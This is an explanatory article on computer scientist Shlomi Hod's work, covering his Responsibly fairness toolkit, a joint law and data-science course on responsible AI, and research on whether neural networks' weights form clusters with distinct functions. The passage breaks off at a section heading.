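# Shlomi Hod's research on modularity in neural networks, responsible AI and data privacy

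## Shlomi Hod's career, fairness toolkit and teaching

Shlomi Hod is a computer scientist who works on responsible AI, which aims to make automated systems consistent with values such as fairness, accountability and privacy. As an intern in 2019, he joined a project on whether trained neural networks divide into groups of neurons with separate functions. He has also written software and taught courses on bias in automated decisions. During his doctorate he turned to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the probability of any published output. He used it to help Israel's Ministry of Health release its birth records for 2014.

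### Career

According to Foresight Institute's *Shlomi Hod*, a profile in his own words, Hod led an algorithmic research team in cybersecurity and then co-founded the Israeli Cyber Education Center, where he led the development of nationwide computing programmes for children and teenagers. The center aims to increase social mobility for groups underrepresented in the technology industry, including women and minorities. He also co-wrote a Hebrew textbook on computer networks.

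In the summer of 2019, Hod interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, where he worked on neural network interpretability. He then did a doctorate in computer science at Boston University under the cryptographer Ran Canetti. In 2020 and 2021 he was also an associate at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. According to HIIG's *Shlomi Hod*, he helped run a two-week research clinic there on gender stereotyping by the algorithms that target job advertisements. In the summer of 2022 he worked at Twitter, using human-in-the-loop research on the company's models for detecting toxic posts. From September 2023 he spent a year at Columbia University with Rachel Cummings, a specialist in differential privacy, and in the summer of 2024 he was a fellow at Harvard with OpenDP, which develops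 open-source software for differential privacy. In 2025 he was a senior researcher on data privacy at Germany's Institute for Employment Research.

Hod's most recent position with a date attached is at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. PyCon DE & PyData's *Shlomi Hod*, a speaker page for a tutorial on differential privacy that he was scheduled to give with Marcel Neunhoeffer on 16 April 2026, lists him as a researcher there. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Shlomi Hod, PhD* gives his title as associate researcher. According to GovWare's *Shlomi Hod*, in October 2025 he was a senior advisor at Red Alpha Cybersecurity, where he led the courses on AI and data, and a co-founder of Praixf.ai, a responsible AI consultancy.

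Hod seems to have dropped interpretability from his plans. USENIX's *Shlomi Hod*, a biography from his doctoral years, lists methods for interpreting neural networks among his interests. The Foresight Institute profile, which he wrote after finishing the doctorate, instead lists technical AI governance, differential privacy that organisations can deploy, and evidence for policymaking.

### The Responsibly toolkit

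In August 2018, before the internship, Hod released a Python package, first called *ethically*, for reducing gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. By the time he renamed it *Responsibly* in July 2019, it covered much more. Hod (2018) describes it as a toolkit primarily for auditing machine learning systems for bias and secondarily for correcting them. He intended it for practitioners, researchers and learners, so he built it to work with the Python tools they already use, especially scikit-learn.

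The toolkit has three sub-packages. The first, `responsibly.dataset`, contains common benchmark datasets for fairness research. The second, `responsibly.we`, measures and reduces bias in word embeddings. For example, it can measure whether the numbers for "nurse" are closer to those for "she" than to those for "he", and by how much. It can also remove the gender component from words that should be neutral. The third, `responsibly.fairness`, deals with classifiers that give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to grant a loan. In his release notes for *Responsibly*, Hod mentions worked demonstrations on FICO credit scores and on COMPAS, a system that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending.

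For this third sub-package, Hod followed *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness, and the book's chapter *Classification* reduces them to three. Here G stands for the group a person belongs to, Y for the true outcome (qualified or not) and R for the classifier's answer.

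*Independence* requires R to be statistically independent of G. For a yes-or-no classifier, this means every group has the same acceptance rate. *Separation* requires R to be independent of G among people with the same Y, so qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in every group, and so do unqualified people. *Sufficiency* requires Y to be independent of G among people with the same R, so the share of accepted people who are qualified is the same in every group, as is the share of rejected people who are qualified.

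The differences show up in an example with two groups of 100 applicants, where 50 are qualified in group A and 20 in group B. A classifier accepts 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified applicants in both groups. It therefore accepts 40 qualified and 5 unqualified applicants in group A, and 16 qualified and 8 unqualified applicants in group B.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Criterion |
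|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants accepted | 45% | 24% | Independence fails |
| Share of the qualified accepted | 80% | 80% | Separation holds |
| Share of the unqualified accepted | 10% | 10% | Separation holds |
| Share of the accepted who are qualified | 89% | 67% | Sufficiency fails |
| Share of the rejected who are qualified | 18% | 5% | Sufficiency fails |

A looser version of independence requires only that the lower acceptance rate be at least 80% of the higher one, a threshold that some scholars relate to the "80 percent rule" in US discrimination law. The classifier fails this version too, since 24 is about 53% of 45.

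These failures would also occur with other numbers. Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, t the acceptance rate among the qualified and f the rate among the unqualified. The group's overall acceptance rate is qt + (1 − q)f. If t and f are the same in both groups, as separation requires, the acceptance rates differ by the difference in q multiplied by (t − f), here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With unequal q, the gap closes only when t equals f, which would make the classifier as likely to accept an unqualified person as a qualified one. Sufficiency also fails, because the odds that an accepted person is qualified are q/(1 − q) multiplied by t/f, or 8 to 1 in group A and 2 to 1 in group B. When the groups differ in q, separation and sufficiency cannot both hold unless the classifier makes no mistakes.

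Somebody therefore has to choose a criterion, and each has known weaknesses. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. It satisfies independence, but the second group's recruits will do worse on average and give their group a bad track record. Separation treats the label "qualified" as correct, although past injustice may have shaped who gets it. It can also reduce accuracy, because the best available predictor will generally have unequal error rates when the groups differ in q. The reply is that unequal error rates show who is harmed by the mistakes, and that measuring them gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data. Sufficiency is too easy to satisfy. Ordinary training often produces it on its own, provided that the model can infer group membership, so an auditor learns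 little from a system that passes.

Responsibly can also adjust a finished model. Most classifiers produce a score and accept everyone above some threshold. To reach separation, the software searches for a threshold in each group at which both error rates match, and adds some randomness where no pair of thresholds will do. The thresholds may therefore differ by group, and the software can't determine whether the law permits that. In *Demographic Classification Fairness Criteria*, the notes in Responsibly AI's source code, Hod writes that the criteria serve "to measure unfairness, rather than to prove fairness", a caution he took from a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues.

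The toolkit looks dormant. Its latest release, version 0.1.3, dates from 2 April 2021 and mostly fixed dependencies on other packages. Ecosyste.ms' *ResponsiblyAI/responsibly*, an April 2025 index entry for the code, lists the last change on 17 November 2023 and eleven open issues, though Hod had not formally archived the project. Four people had contributed 271 changes and, judging by the entry's figures, one of them made 261.

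Such a history is common in this field. In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) examined 61 fairness tools on GitHub and classed 32.2% as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived. They counted a project as active if it had at least one change in the previous six months, a test that Responsibly would have failed in April 2025. Projects from industry and other non-academic organisations fared best. Anyone who adopts Responsibly now would probably have to fix problems themselves, but its definitions are still current, and it may still be useful to the learners Hod intended it for.

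### "Data Science Meets Law" and the course

Choosing among fairness criteria takes legal and moral judgment as well as statistics. Hod and his colleagues designed a course on responsible AI around this observation, and explained it in "Data Science Meets Law", a 2022 article in *Communications of the ACM*. They argue that lawyers and data scientists need to work together from the design stage of a system, because each has knowledge the other lacks and neither can easily tell what they are missing.

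They open with an invented case in which the legal counsel of a social media platform asks the data science team to balance the removal of inciting posts against freedom of speech. The team reports that its algorithm catches 90% of inciting posts and that only 20% of what it removes is harmless. The counsel looks at a few dozen removals, finds posts that are clearly not inciting, and concludes that the system is broken. After the team raises the threshold, only 5% of removals are harmless, but the system catches just 70% of inciting posts, and the counsel is still dissatisfied.

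Suppose that users write 1,000 inciting posts. At the first setting, the system removes 900 of them along with 225 harmless posts. At the second, it removes 700 along with about 37 harmless ones. The new threshold therefore spares some 188 harmless posts but lets 200 more inciting ones through. Data scientists call this the trade-off between precision (the share of removals that are correct) and recall (the share of inciting posts that the system removes), and the counsel had never encountered it. The team had overlooked a problem too. The definition of incitement it had used to label the training data was too crude, and no threshold could fix that. The counsel could have helped with the definition at the start, when it was easy to change.

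The story is weak evidence because it shows how such a misunderstanding could arise but not how often one does. Still, it is an example of the kind of error that is hardest to fix late. Changing a threshold takes minutes, whereas fixing a bad definition of the target requires relabelling the data and retraining the model.

The first course ran in May 2020, online because of the pandemic, with about 20 students from each discipline and six four-hour sessions. Responsibly AI's *Spring 2020* syllabus lists Avigdor Gal of the Technion and Niva Elkin-Koren of the University of Haifa as instructors, and Hod as one of three teaching fellows. Each class had one central task that a mixed team could finish only by combining both kinds of training. In the class on autonomous vehicles, students had to audit a model for recognising traffic signs, and check whether its training had covered all weather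 conditions, in order to argue over who was liable for a fault. In another class, they took opposing sides in a lawsuit over discriminatory hiring software. They also played regulators who had to decide whether a credit-scoring system provided adequate explanations. Further classes covered geolocation and privacy, and content moderation. For the final project, each team wrote a new case study.

In the hiring class, students took up the dispute over fairness criteria. Data science students proposed definitions that they could compute, such as equal false-positive rates. Law students preferred the counterfactual question of whether the decision would have been different if the person's sex or race had been different. Together they concluded that measurable definitions do not fully capture fairness and that human context also matters. Hod and his co-authors share this view. The worked example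 above gives it some support, because an employer could not use the rates in the table to determine which rates ought to be equal, or whether "qualified" was a fair label to begin with.

The students found these exercises difficult. One data science student thought of leaving during the lawsuit exercise because they felt they couldn't argue as the lawyers did and therefore had nothing to offer. In the credit-scoring class, a law student near the top of her year told the staff she had never been so frustrated, because for the first time she understood nothing and had no idea how to go on. For the 2022 edition, the designers added a gentler opening class in which teams weigh human values against the constraints on a system's design.

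At the end of the 2020 course, 35 of the 44 people in the class answered a survey, and 33 of them said they would recommend the course to a fellow student to a great or very great extent. Even if all nine who did not reply disliked the course, three-quarters of the class would still have recommended it. Respondents thought the mixed teams were the most important part, and their most common request was for less intense classes. But a satisfaction survey with no comparison group cannot show that the students learned to work across disciplines, or that they learned more than they would have from an ethics module in an ordinary computing degree, still less that the systems they later build or regulate are any better. To show that, somebody would have to give the same joint task to people who had taken the course and to similar people who had not, ideally some time afterwards. Hod and his co-authors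 acknowledge part of the difficulty when they ask what it means to be competent in responsible AI.

Hod took a condensed version of the course to Washington in August 2023, invited by the office of Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico. Stanton's *Demystifying AI to Mitigate its Negative Consequences* describes a two-day workshop in which congressional staff designed and analysed AI systems and traced how design choices led to legal and ethical consequences. Boston University, the Technion, Tel Aviv University and the engineers' association IEEE-USA sponsored it. Hod told Stanton that foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, let developers build systems that appear to work without properly evaluating their performance. He wanted staff to understand the technology's limits and how to deploy it safely, "if at all in its current state". He has since run workshops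 for the US Department of Commerce and the German Federal Foreign Office.

His policy writing has focused on privacy. In *Increasing Responsible Data Sharing Capacity throughout Government*, Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2025) urged US agencies to consider privacy-enhancing technologies, such as differential privacy, whenever they share data. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a step-by-step procedure for deciding whether to use these technologies, and the Office of Management and Budget to require agencies to follow it. They accepted that agencies following the procedure would sometimes decide against using them. They also proposed a corps of specialists whom the government could lend to agencies that lacked the expertise.

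Hod moved up from teaching fellow to instructor of the course, and in spring 2024 he taught an edition for Boston University and Berkeley with Talia Schwartz, a legal scholar, according to Responsibly AI's *Spring 2024* syllabus. By then the course had a class on generative AI, and its final project had become an audit of an AI system. Gal and Elkin-Koren again led the edition that ran from March to June 2026 for students of Tel Aviv University and the Technion, and Responsibly AI's *Spring 2026* staff list does not include Hod. He and his colleagues have released the teaching materials for others to use.

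### Neural networks and the case for modules

At CHAI in 2019, Hod worked on understanding the internal workings of neural networks, whereas a fairness audit only compares a classifier's inputs and outputs.

A neural network is a large formula made of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, such a neuron outputs max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). A weight acts as the strength of a connection between two neurons. If it is close to zero, the first neuron hardly affects the second. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer passes its outputs to the next, from the raw input (such as the pixels of a photograph) to the final output. Training adjusts the weights in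 many small steps to bring the network's outputs on known examples closer to the correct ones. Engineers don't choose the individual weights, so they don't know beforehand what a given neuron will respond to.

The 2019 research involves two kinds of network. In a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so two neighbouring layers of 256 neurons have 65,536 weights between them. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters over an image. A three-by-three-pixel filter has only nine weights for a greyscale image, and the network reuses them at every position, so it can detect the same small pattern, such as an edge, anywhere in the image.

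Engineers use techniques such as pruning and dropout to alter a network's weights or the way it learns them. *Pruning* sets the smallest weights to zero during or after training, on the theory that they contribute little. In the research that Hod joined, pruning continued until 90% of the weights were zero, which would leave about 6,550 of the 65,536 in the example. *Dropout* switches off random neurons at each step of training, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. This reduces overfitting, the tendency to memorise the training examples instead of learning something general. Both techniques plausibly affect how a network distributes computation among its neurons, although engineers did not devise them to make networks easier to understand.

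*Interpretability* research tries to explain what goes on inside a trained neural network. A large part of the difficulty is size, because a neuron's role depends on the others it works with. Among 1,000 neurons, 499,500 pairs might interact. If the neurons instead fell into ten modules of 100, with only weak links between modules, an investigator would have 49,500 pairs to consider inside the modules plus 45 pairs of modules, about a tenth as many. Programmers divide software into functions for a similar reason, so that a person can understand, test or replace one function without reading the rest. In a modular network, one might trace a kind of mistake to a single module and leave the others alone.

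Networks may not divide so neatly into parts. Ordinary training rewards correct answers but doesn't directly reward this kind of structure, and a single neuron can take part in several unrelated computations. Even if neurons do form weakly linked groups, those groups might not do anything that a person has a word for. Researchers therefore have to find out whether the weights divide the neurons into groups with little connection between them, and whether each group does a job of its own. Hod worked on both questions with Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper and others. They started with the weights, which they could examine without showing the network any images.

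## Whether a network's weights divide into clusters

Filan and Hod contributed equally to *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which measures how well small MLPs trained on images divide into groups of neurons. In 2021, Filan, Casper and colleagues, with Hod as third author, replaced it with *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, a larger study that also covered CNNs. The new title is more cautious because "modular" suggests parts with separate functions, while a network is *clusterable* if its neurons form groups with strong internal connections and weak connections between groups, whatever the groups do. The researchers hoped that clusters would turn out to be modules. In the doctoral thesis *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), Filan writes that some form of modularity seems to be a prerequisite for understanding a network as a computer program with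 many steps.

### From weights to a score

The method starts by turning the network into a graph, a set of points joined by edges. In an MLP, every neuron is a point, including the input pixels and the outputs. An edge joins two neurons in neighbouring layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them, so −5 counts as much as 5. In a CNN, each point is a channel, which is the output of one filter across the whole image. The weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights connecting them. This graph omits the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

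The *normalized cut*, or n-cut, then scores any division of the graph into groups X₁ to Xₖ:

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group Xᵢ. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), adds up the weights of all edges attached to each neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice. A low n-cut means little weight crosses between groups.

Suppose a network has inputs a and c and outputs b and d. The edges a–b and c–d each have weight 5, c–b has weight 1, and a–d has weight 0. If the groups are {a, b} and {c, d}, the edges between them have a total weight of 1. Each group has a volume of 11, so the n-cut is 1/11 + 1/11, or about 0.18. If the groups are instead the inputs {a, c} and the outputs {b, d}, every edge crosses between them and the n-cut is 11/11 + 11/11 = 2.

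Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of weight that crosses a boundary. More exactly, it gives the probability of leaving a randomly chosen group by following one of its neurons' edges, picked in proportion to weight. In the example, the good division gives 9% and the bad one 100%. Filan and colleagues mostly used 12 clusters, and their untrained MLPs had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, so about 86% of the weight crossed. Sorting neurons into 12 equal groups at random would give about 92%, so an untrained network is barely clusterable.

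Finding the best division of a network's neurons is computationally intractable in general, so both papers use *spectral clustering*, an approximate method. It represents the graph as a matrix called the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A), where A holds the edge weights and D the total weight at each neuron. The k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each neuron k coordinates, and strongly linked neurons tend to get similar coordinates. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the neurons into k groups by how close their coordinates are. In the four-neuron example, the first eigenvector has the same value for every neuron, so it doesn't separate them. The second gives a, b, c and d the values 1, 0.83, −0.83 and −1, and the signs separate {a, b} from {c, d}. The second eigenvector's eigenvalue is 1/6, or about 0.17, just under the n-cut of 0.18.

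A network with a low n-cut has high *absolute clusterability*, but this may only be because most of its weights are close to zero, which leaves many places to cut without removing much weight. So the researchers also shuffled the weights at random within each layer, clustered the shuffled copies and compared the scores. A network has high *relative clusterability* if its n-cut is low compared with those of its shuffles. The two measures can differ even in the small example. Its four weights (5, 5, 1 and 0) have 12 possible arrangements. The lowest possible n-cut is 0.18 in four of them and 1.05 in the other eight. The network is very clusterable in absolute terms, but a third of its shuffles do just as well, so its structure could easily be due to chance.

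### Pruned MLPs and random labels

The 2020 experiments divided each pruned network into four clusters and tested whether its n-cut was lower than those of all 320 of its shuffles. Filan and colleagues report that on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, 7 of 10 networks trained without dropout passed, as did all 10 trained with it. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing, all 10 passed both with and without dropout. Dropout also widened the gap between the networks' n-cuts and those of their shuffles. On MNIST, the average n-cut was 2.00 without dropout and 1.84 with it, compared with about 2.04 for the shuffles in both cases.

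To check whether these clusters were a side effect of the training algorithm, unrelated to the task, the researchers trained MLPs on 60,000 images of pure noise with random labels. The networks stayed at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. Before pruning, their n-cuts (again with 12 clusters) averaged 10.3, the same as in untrained networks. After pruning, they averaged about 9.3, and so did their shuffles. None of the 20 networks passed the test, and training for a thousand passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference.

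When the researchers cut the dataset to 3,000 noise images and made it easier to memorise, the networks trained without dropout got every training label right. All 10 of them now scored lower than all their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 8.75 against 9.15 for the shuffles. With dropout, which hindered memorising, average accuracy was only 21% and six out of ten networks did so. Clusterability therefore seems to come with learning, and running the optimizer is not enough to produce it.

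The same experiment weakens the case that clusters are meaningful. Networks that memorised randomly labelled noise were as clusterable as networks that had learned to recognise digits and were pruned the same way, even though the noise contains no strokes, shapes or other sub-tasks that a person could name. The noise results also show that pruning alone accounts for roughly two-thirds of the drop in n-cut from about 10.3 in an untrained MLP to 8.88 in a pruned MNIST network, because that much of the drop occurs in networks that have learned nothing.

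In a further test, the researchers shuffled only the non-zero weights, so each copy kept the same connections as the original. The trained networks they show were more clusterable than these copies, which were in turn more clusterable than copies with all their weights shuffled. Clusterability therefore depends on both which connections remain after pruning and how strong they are.

### Larger networks and other training methods

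For the 2021 paper, the researchers trained five networks in each condition and compared each with 50 shuffles, so a network that scored below all of them had a p-value under 0.02. They also tried two common ways of keeping weights small. L1 regularization penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values during training, and L2 the sum of their squares. The table gives some of the average scores. VGG is a family of deep CNNs, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs.

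| Network and data | Training | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Pruning and L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | L2, no pruning | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
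| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Pruning and dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The evidence that MLPs' weights divide into clusters is solid when the networks are trained without L1 or L2 regularization. All 20 such networks passed the test for clustering, on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with or without pruning and dropout. But the clusters are far from separate, since about 70% of the weight crosses between them even in the pruned networks trained with dropout.

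Results for CNNs are mixed. Pruning never made the small CNNs relatively clusterable. L2 did, but only before pruning. The VGG networks were consistently relatively clusterable only with both pruning and dropout, though four out of five also were when L2 was added. Pruning, unlike dropout, is not standard practice for such networks.

Some of the failures are very large, such as 10.06 against 2.72 for the MLPs with L1. This is probably because L1 leaves only a few sizeable weights. When shuffling scatters these at random, they form small fragments that the algorithm can separate by cutting almost no weight, whereas in a working network they must link up from input to output. If so, a bad relative score may show only that shuffling broke the copies apart, and it is weak evidence that the original has no groups.

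The researchers also downloaded six large CNNs already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared each with 100 shuffles. Five of the six had a lower n-cut than every shuffle, and the sixth, Inception-V3, had a lower n-cut than all but one. These are the most realistic networks in the paper, but the differences are small. ResNet-50's n-cut was 4.125, 1.4% below the average of 4.185 for its shuffles. The shuffles varied so little that even this gap was about 60 standard deviations. VGG-16's n-cut was 5% below the average for its shuffles. ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, whose n-cut was 2.906, have low absolute scores mostly because of their architecture, since their shuffles score nearly as low.

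### Tasks that ought to produce clusters

If clusters arise because parts of a network compute different things independently, a task with independent parts should produce more of them. Filan and colleagues tested this by squeezing two images side by side into one. In the "halves-diff" version, the images came from random classes, and the correct answer was the last digit of the sum of their class numbers. A network could devote some neurons to each half and combine the results at the end. In the "halves-same" version, both images belonged to the same class and the answer was that class, so there was less reason to process the halves separately.

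The results for the pruned MNIST networks fit the prediction well. Their n-cut was 0.72 below the shuffles' average for halves-diff and only 0.11 below for halves-same. On Fashion-MNIST the gaps were closer, at 0.41 and 0.35, and the raw n-cut was higher for halves-diff (8.64 against 8.45). Halves-diff is also a harder task because it requires arithmetic, which confounds the comparison. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was about 72% for halves-diff and 94% for halves-same.

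For CNNs, which apply the same filters at every position, the researchers put the two images in separate input channels instead. Networks trained on these "stack-diff" images had somewhat lower n-cuts than those trained on "stack-same". But only 4 of the 20 had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, and none of the pruned ones did.

MLPs trained to compute 512 polynomials built from the same eight terms, a task with obvious shared parts, were clearly clusterable, and all 10 networks trained without L1 or L2 regularization passed the clusterability test. The researchers also trained networks on a mixture of MNIST and images of vertical lines, expecting separate regions to handle the two kinds of image. They predicted that these networks would have lower n-cuts than networks trained on either kind alone, but the n-cuts fell between the two. Independent sub-tasks may therefore encourage clusters,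 but they don't reliably produce them.

### Making networks more clusterable

One of the 2021 paper's two methods for making networks more clusterable adds a penalty to training. The k-th smallest eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian is close to zero when the graph nearly separates into k pieces, so reducing that eigenvalue should lower the n-cut. The eigenvalue changes smoothly with the weights, so training can reduce it in the same small steps that reduce the network's errors. The researchers penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues in small MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST images shrunk to seven by seven pixels. They trained 10 networks with the penalty and 10 without, and measured each before and after pruning.

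| Penalty | Pruning | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

No single row of the table supports all of Filan and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty reduces accuracy only slightly and makes networks more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms. The penalty increases absolute clusterability with or without pruning. Without pruning, it doesn't reduce accuracy, but the networks end up less clusterable than their average shuffle. With pruning, they are more clusterable on both measures, but accuracy drops from 93.4% to 89.6%, which increases the number of errors by more than half. *Modular Training of Neural Networks* (2025) later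 introduced a different penalty, a "clusterability loss" meant to keep clusters from interfering with one another.

The other method changes only the initial weights. Before training, it randomly assigns each hidden neuron one of c tags. It then multiplies weights between neurons with different tags by β and weights between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1), which keeps the average size of the weights unchanged. For MLPs, the researchers used ten tags and β = 0.6, so weights between neurons with the same tag were multiplied by 4.6.

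This worked much better. Pruned MNIST networks reached an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 with ordinary initialization, and accuracy was practically the same at 98.3%. On both datasets, with or without pruning, all 20 MLPs had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles. However, the clusters may be left over from the tags. With ten tags, the new factors reduce the share of weight that crosses between differently tagged hidden neurons from 90% to 54% before training begins. The experiment shows that a network can learn when its weights start out divided this way, but it doesn't show that the task required the division.

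CNNs responded much less. The VGG networks' n-cuts stayed at about 8.21 with and without pruning, no better than after ordinary initialization, and none of the networks passed the shuffle test. The small CNNs passed in all 10 cases before pruning, though by narrow margins, and in none after it. However, the researchers set β to 0.8 for CNNs, so same-tag weights started out only 3.5 times as strong as the others, compared with 7.7 times in the MLPs. A larger initial difference might have had more effect.

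### Hard cases for the definition

The n-cut depends on the weights, and many different sets of weights compute the same function. A neuron that outputs max(0, z) outputs exactly twice as much if its incoming weights and constant double. Halving its outgoing weights then cancels the change, so the network gives the same answer to every input although its graph is different.

In a chain of four neurons (an input, two hidden neurons and an output) whose three weights are all 2, cutting the chain in the middle gives an n-cut of 2/6 + 2/6, or 0.67. Rescaling the two hidden neurons can change the weights to 4, 0.5 and 4. Their product is still 8 and, with the constants adjusted to match, the network computes the same function. The n-cut falls to 0.12, although the computation is no more modular than before.

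Filan and colleagues recognised that this trick would lower their penalty. To prevent this, they rescaled each hidden neuron after every training step with the penalty, so that its incoming weights and constant had a combined length of √2, and adjusted the outgoing weights to compensate. They describe this rescaling only for that experiment, and the other MLP results use the weights as training left them. The trick does not lower the loss in ordinary training, so it probably did not create the main results. But dropout, L1 and L2 could each affect the relative scale of neurons, which may explain some of the differences between training methods. Repeating the measurements after rescaling every network in the same way would settle the matter with little extra work.

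The results for MLPs were similar with 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters, but with two clusters none of the 40 MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks passed. This is probably because the best way to split a layered network in two is between its early and late layers. Shuffling weights within layers preserves that split, so the trained network would divide no better than its shuffled versions.

L2 regularization exposed a different weakness. It occasionally produced MLPs with an n-cut near zero, which should indicate almost perfect separation, but only a few tiny groups of neurons had separated, and most of the network was still connected. An isolated pair of neurons adds nothing to the n-cut, even if the pair is useless. The researchers discarded these networks and retrained until the n-cut was well above zero. That was sensible, but it means that someone had to check more than the score, and that the published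 L2 averages exclude the discarded networks.

Filan and colleagues acknowledge that they failed to make CNNs clusterable by design and that they studied only networks that classify images. Their results do not show whether networks that process language or control a robot divide in the same way.

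## Whether the clusters do distinct jobs

A cluster in the weights may not have a function of its own, as the networks that memorised noise suggest. Neurons scattered across several clusters could also do one job together. To find out what a cluster does, researchers have to switch its neurons off or look at what they respond to.

In *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2021), Hod, Casper and colleagues tested whether clusters behave as separate functional parts. Hod is the first author, though he, Casper and Filan contributed equally, and their co-authors were Cody Wild, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. The researchers later dropped "modularity" from the title, as with the earlier paper on clusters, and renamed the paper *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. That version no longer lists Wild. *Local specialization* is the degree to which separate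 parts of a network perform separate sub-tasks that a person could understand. A 2022 workshop version is titled *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*.

### Importance and coherence

Normally a person would have to inspect each group of neurons to decide whether it performs an understandable sub-task. Hod and colleagues wanted an automatic test, so they started from an idealized modular network in which every sub-task is necessary for good performance, only one group performs each sub-task, and no group performs more than one. Switching off a group would then lower accuracy because no other group could do its sub-task, which they call *importance*. Since each group has a single job, its neurons should also respond to the same features of the input, which they call *coherence*.

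This argument shows what to expect if a group is a module, but the researchers had to infer from their measurements whether it was one. A group can be important because many unrelated computations depend on it, as they might on neurons that detect edges. A real module can look unimportant if other neurons can do the same job. Switching neurons off also gives the later layers inputs unlike any in training, so some of the lost accuracy may come from those unfamiliar inputs and not from the missing sub-task.

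Coherence has similar problems. Hod and colleagues describe how an MLP could add two digits and keep the last digit of the sum. It would need 100 hidden neurons, one for each pair of digits, each with two incoming weights of 1 and a constant of −1. A neuron outputs max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1 when both of its digits are present, and 0 otherwise. These neurons share a sub-task, but no pair of digits activates more than one of them, so they would not be coherent in the intended sense. Near-identical neurons are coherent even if their job is trivial.

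### Comparing clusters with random groups

The researchers built each network's graph in two ways. One used the weights, as in the earlier work. The other linked two neurons by the squared rank correlation between their activity across a set of images, so neurons whose activity tended to rise and fall together or in opposition had a strong link. They clustered each graph both across the whole network and one layer at a time, which made four methods in all. They used 16 clusters for small and medium networks and 32 for networks trained on ImageNet.

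Because early and late layers do different things, Hod and his coauthors split each cluster by layer into *subclusters*. They then compared each subcluster with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer, excluding subclusters that contained only one neuron or a whole layer.

The first comparison was a lesion test. The researchers set all weights into and out of a subcluster to zero and measured its importance by how much accuracy the network lost. They also calculated the accuracy lost for each class of image and subtracted the smallest loss from the largest. They used this range to measure coherence with respect to class, because a wide range would suggest that the subcluster helps to recognise some classes in particular.

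The second comparison used *feature visualization*. Starting from an arbitrary image, an optimizer adjusts the pixels in small steps to make a subcluster's neurons respond as strongly as possible. If one image can excite them all, they probably process similar features, so the researchers scored coherence by the total response, counting strong negative responses as well as positive ones. They also fed the finished image to the network and checked whether the output favoured a particular class.

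They summarised each comparison with two numbers. For the *Fisher statistic*, they ranked each subcluster among the 20 groups (itself and the 19 random ones) and converted rank r to p = (r − 0.5)/20. The statistic is the average of −ln p over the network's subclusters. A subcluster that ranks first has a −ln p of 3.69, and one that ranks last has 0.03. The average expected by chance is 0.98.

The *effect measure* is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the subcluster's result and μ is the mean for its random groups. It ranges from 0 to 2 and equals 1 when a subcluster matches the random mean. The simpler ratio x/μ would require dividing by zero whenever the random groups caused no drop in accuracy.

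The two numbers can support opposite conclusions. Suppose four of ten subclusters rank first, each with an accuracy drop 1.5 times that of the average random group, while the other six rank last, with drops a fifth as large as that average. The Fisher statistic is then 1.49, well above chance, but the effect measure is only 0.68.

### What the tests found

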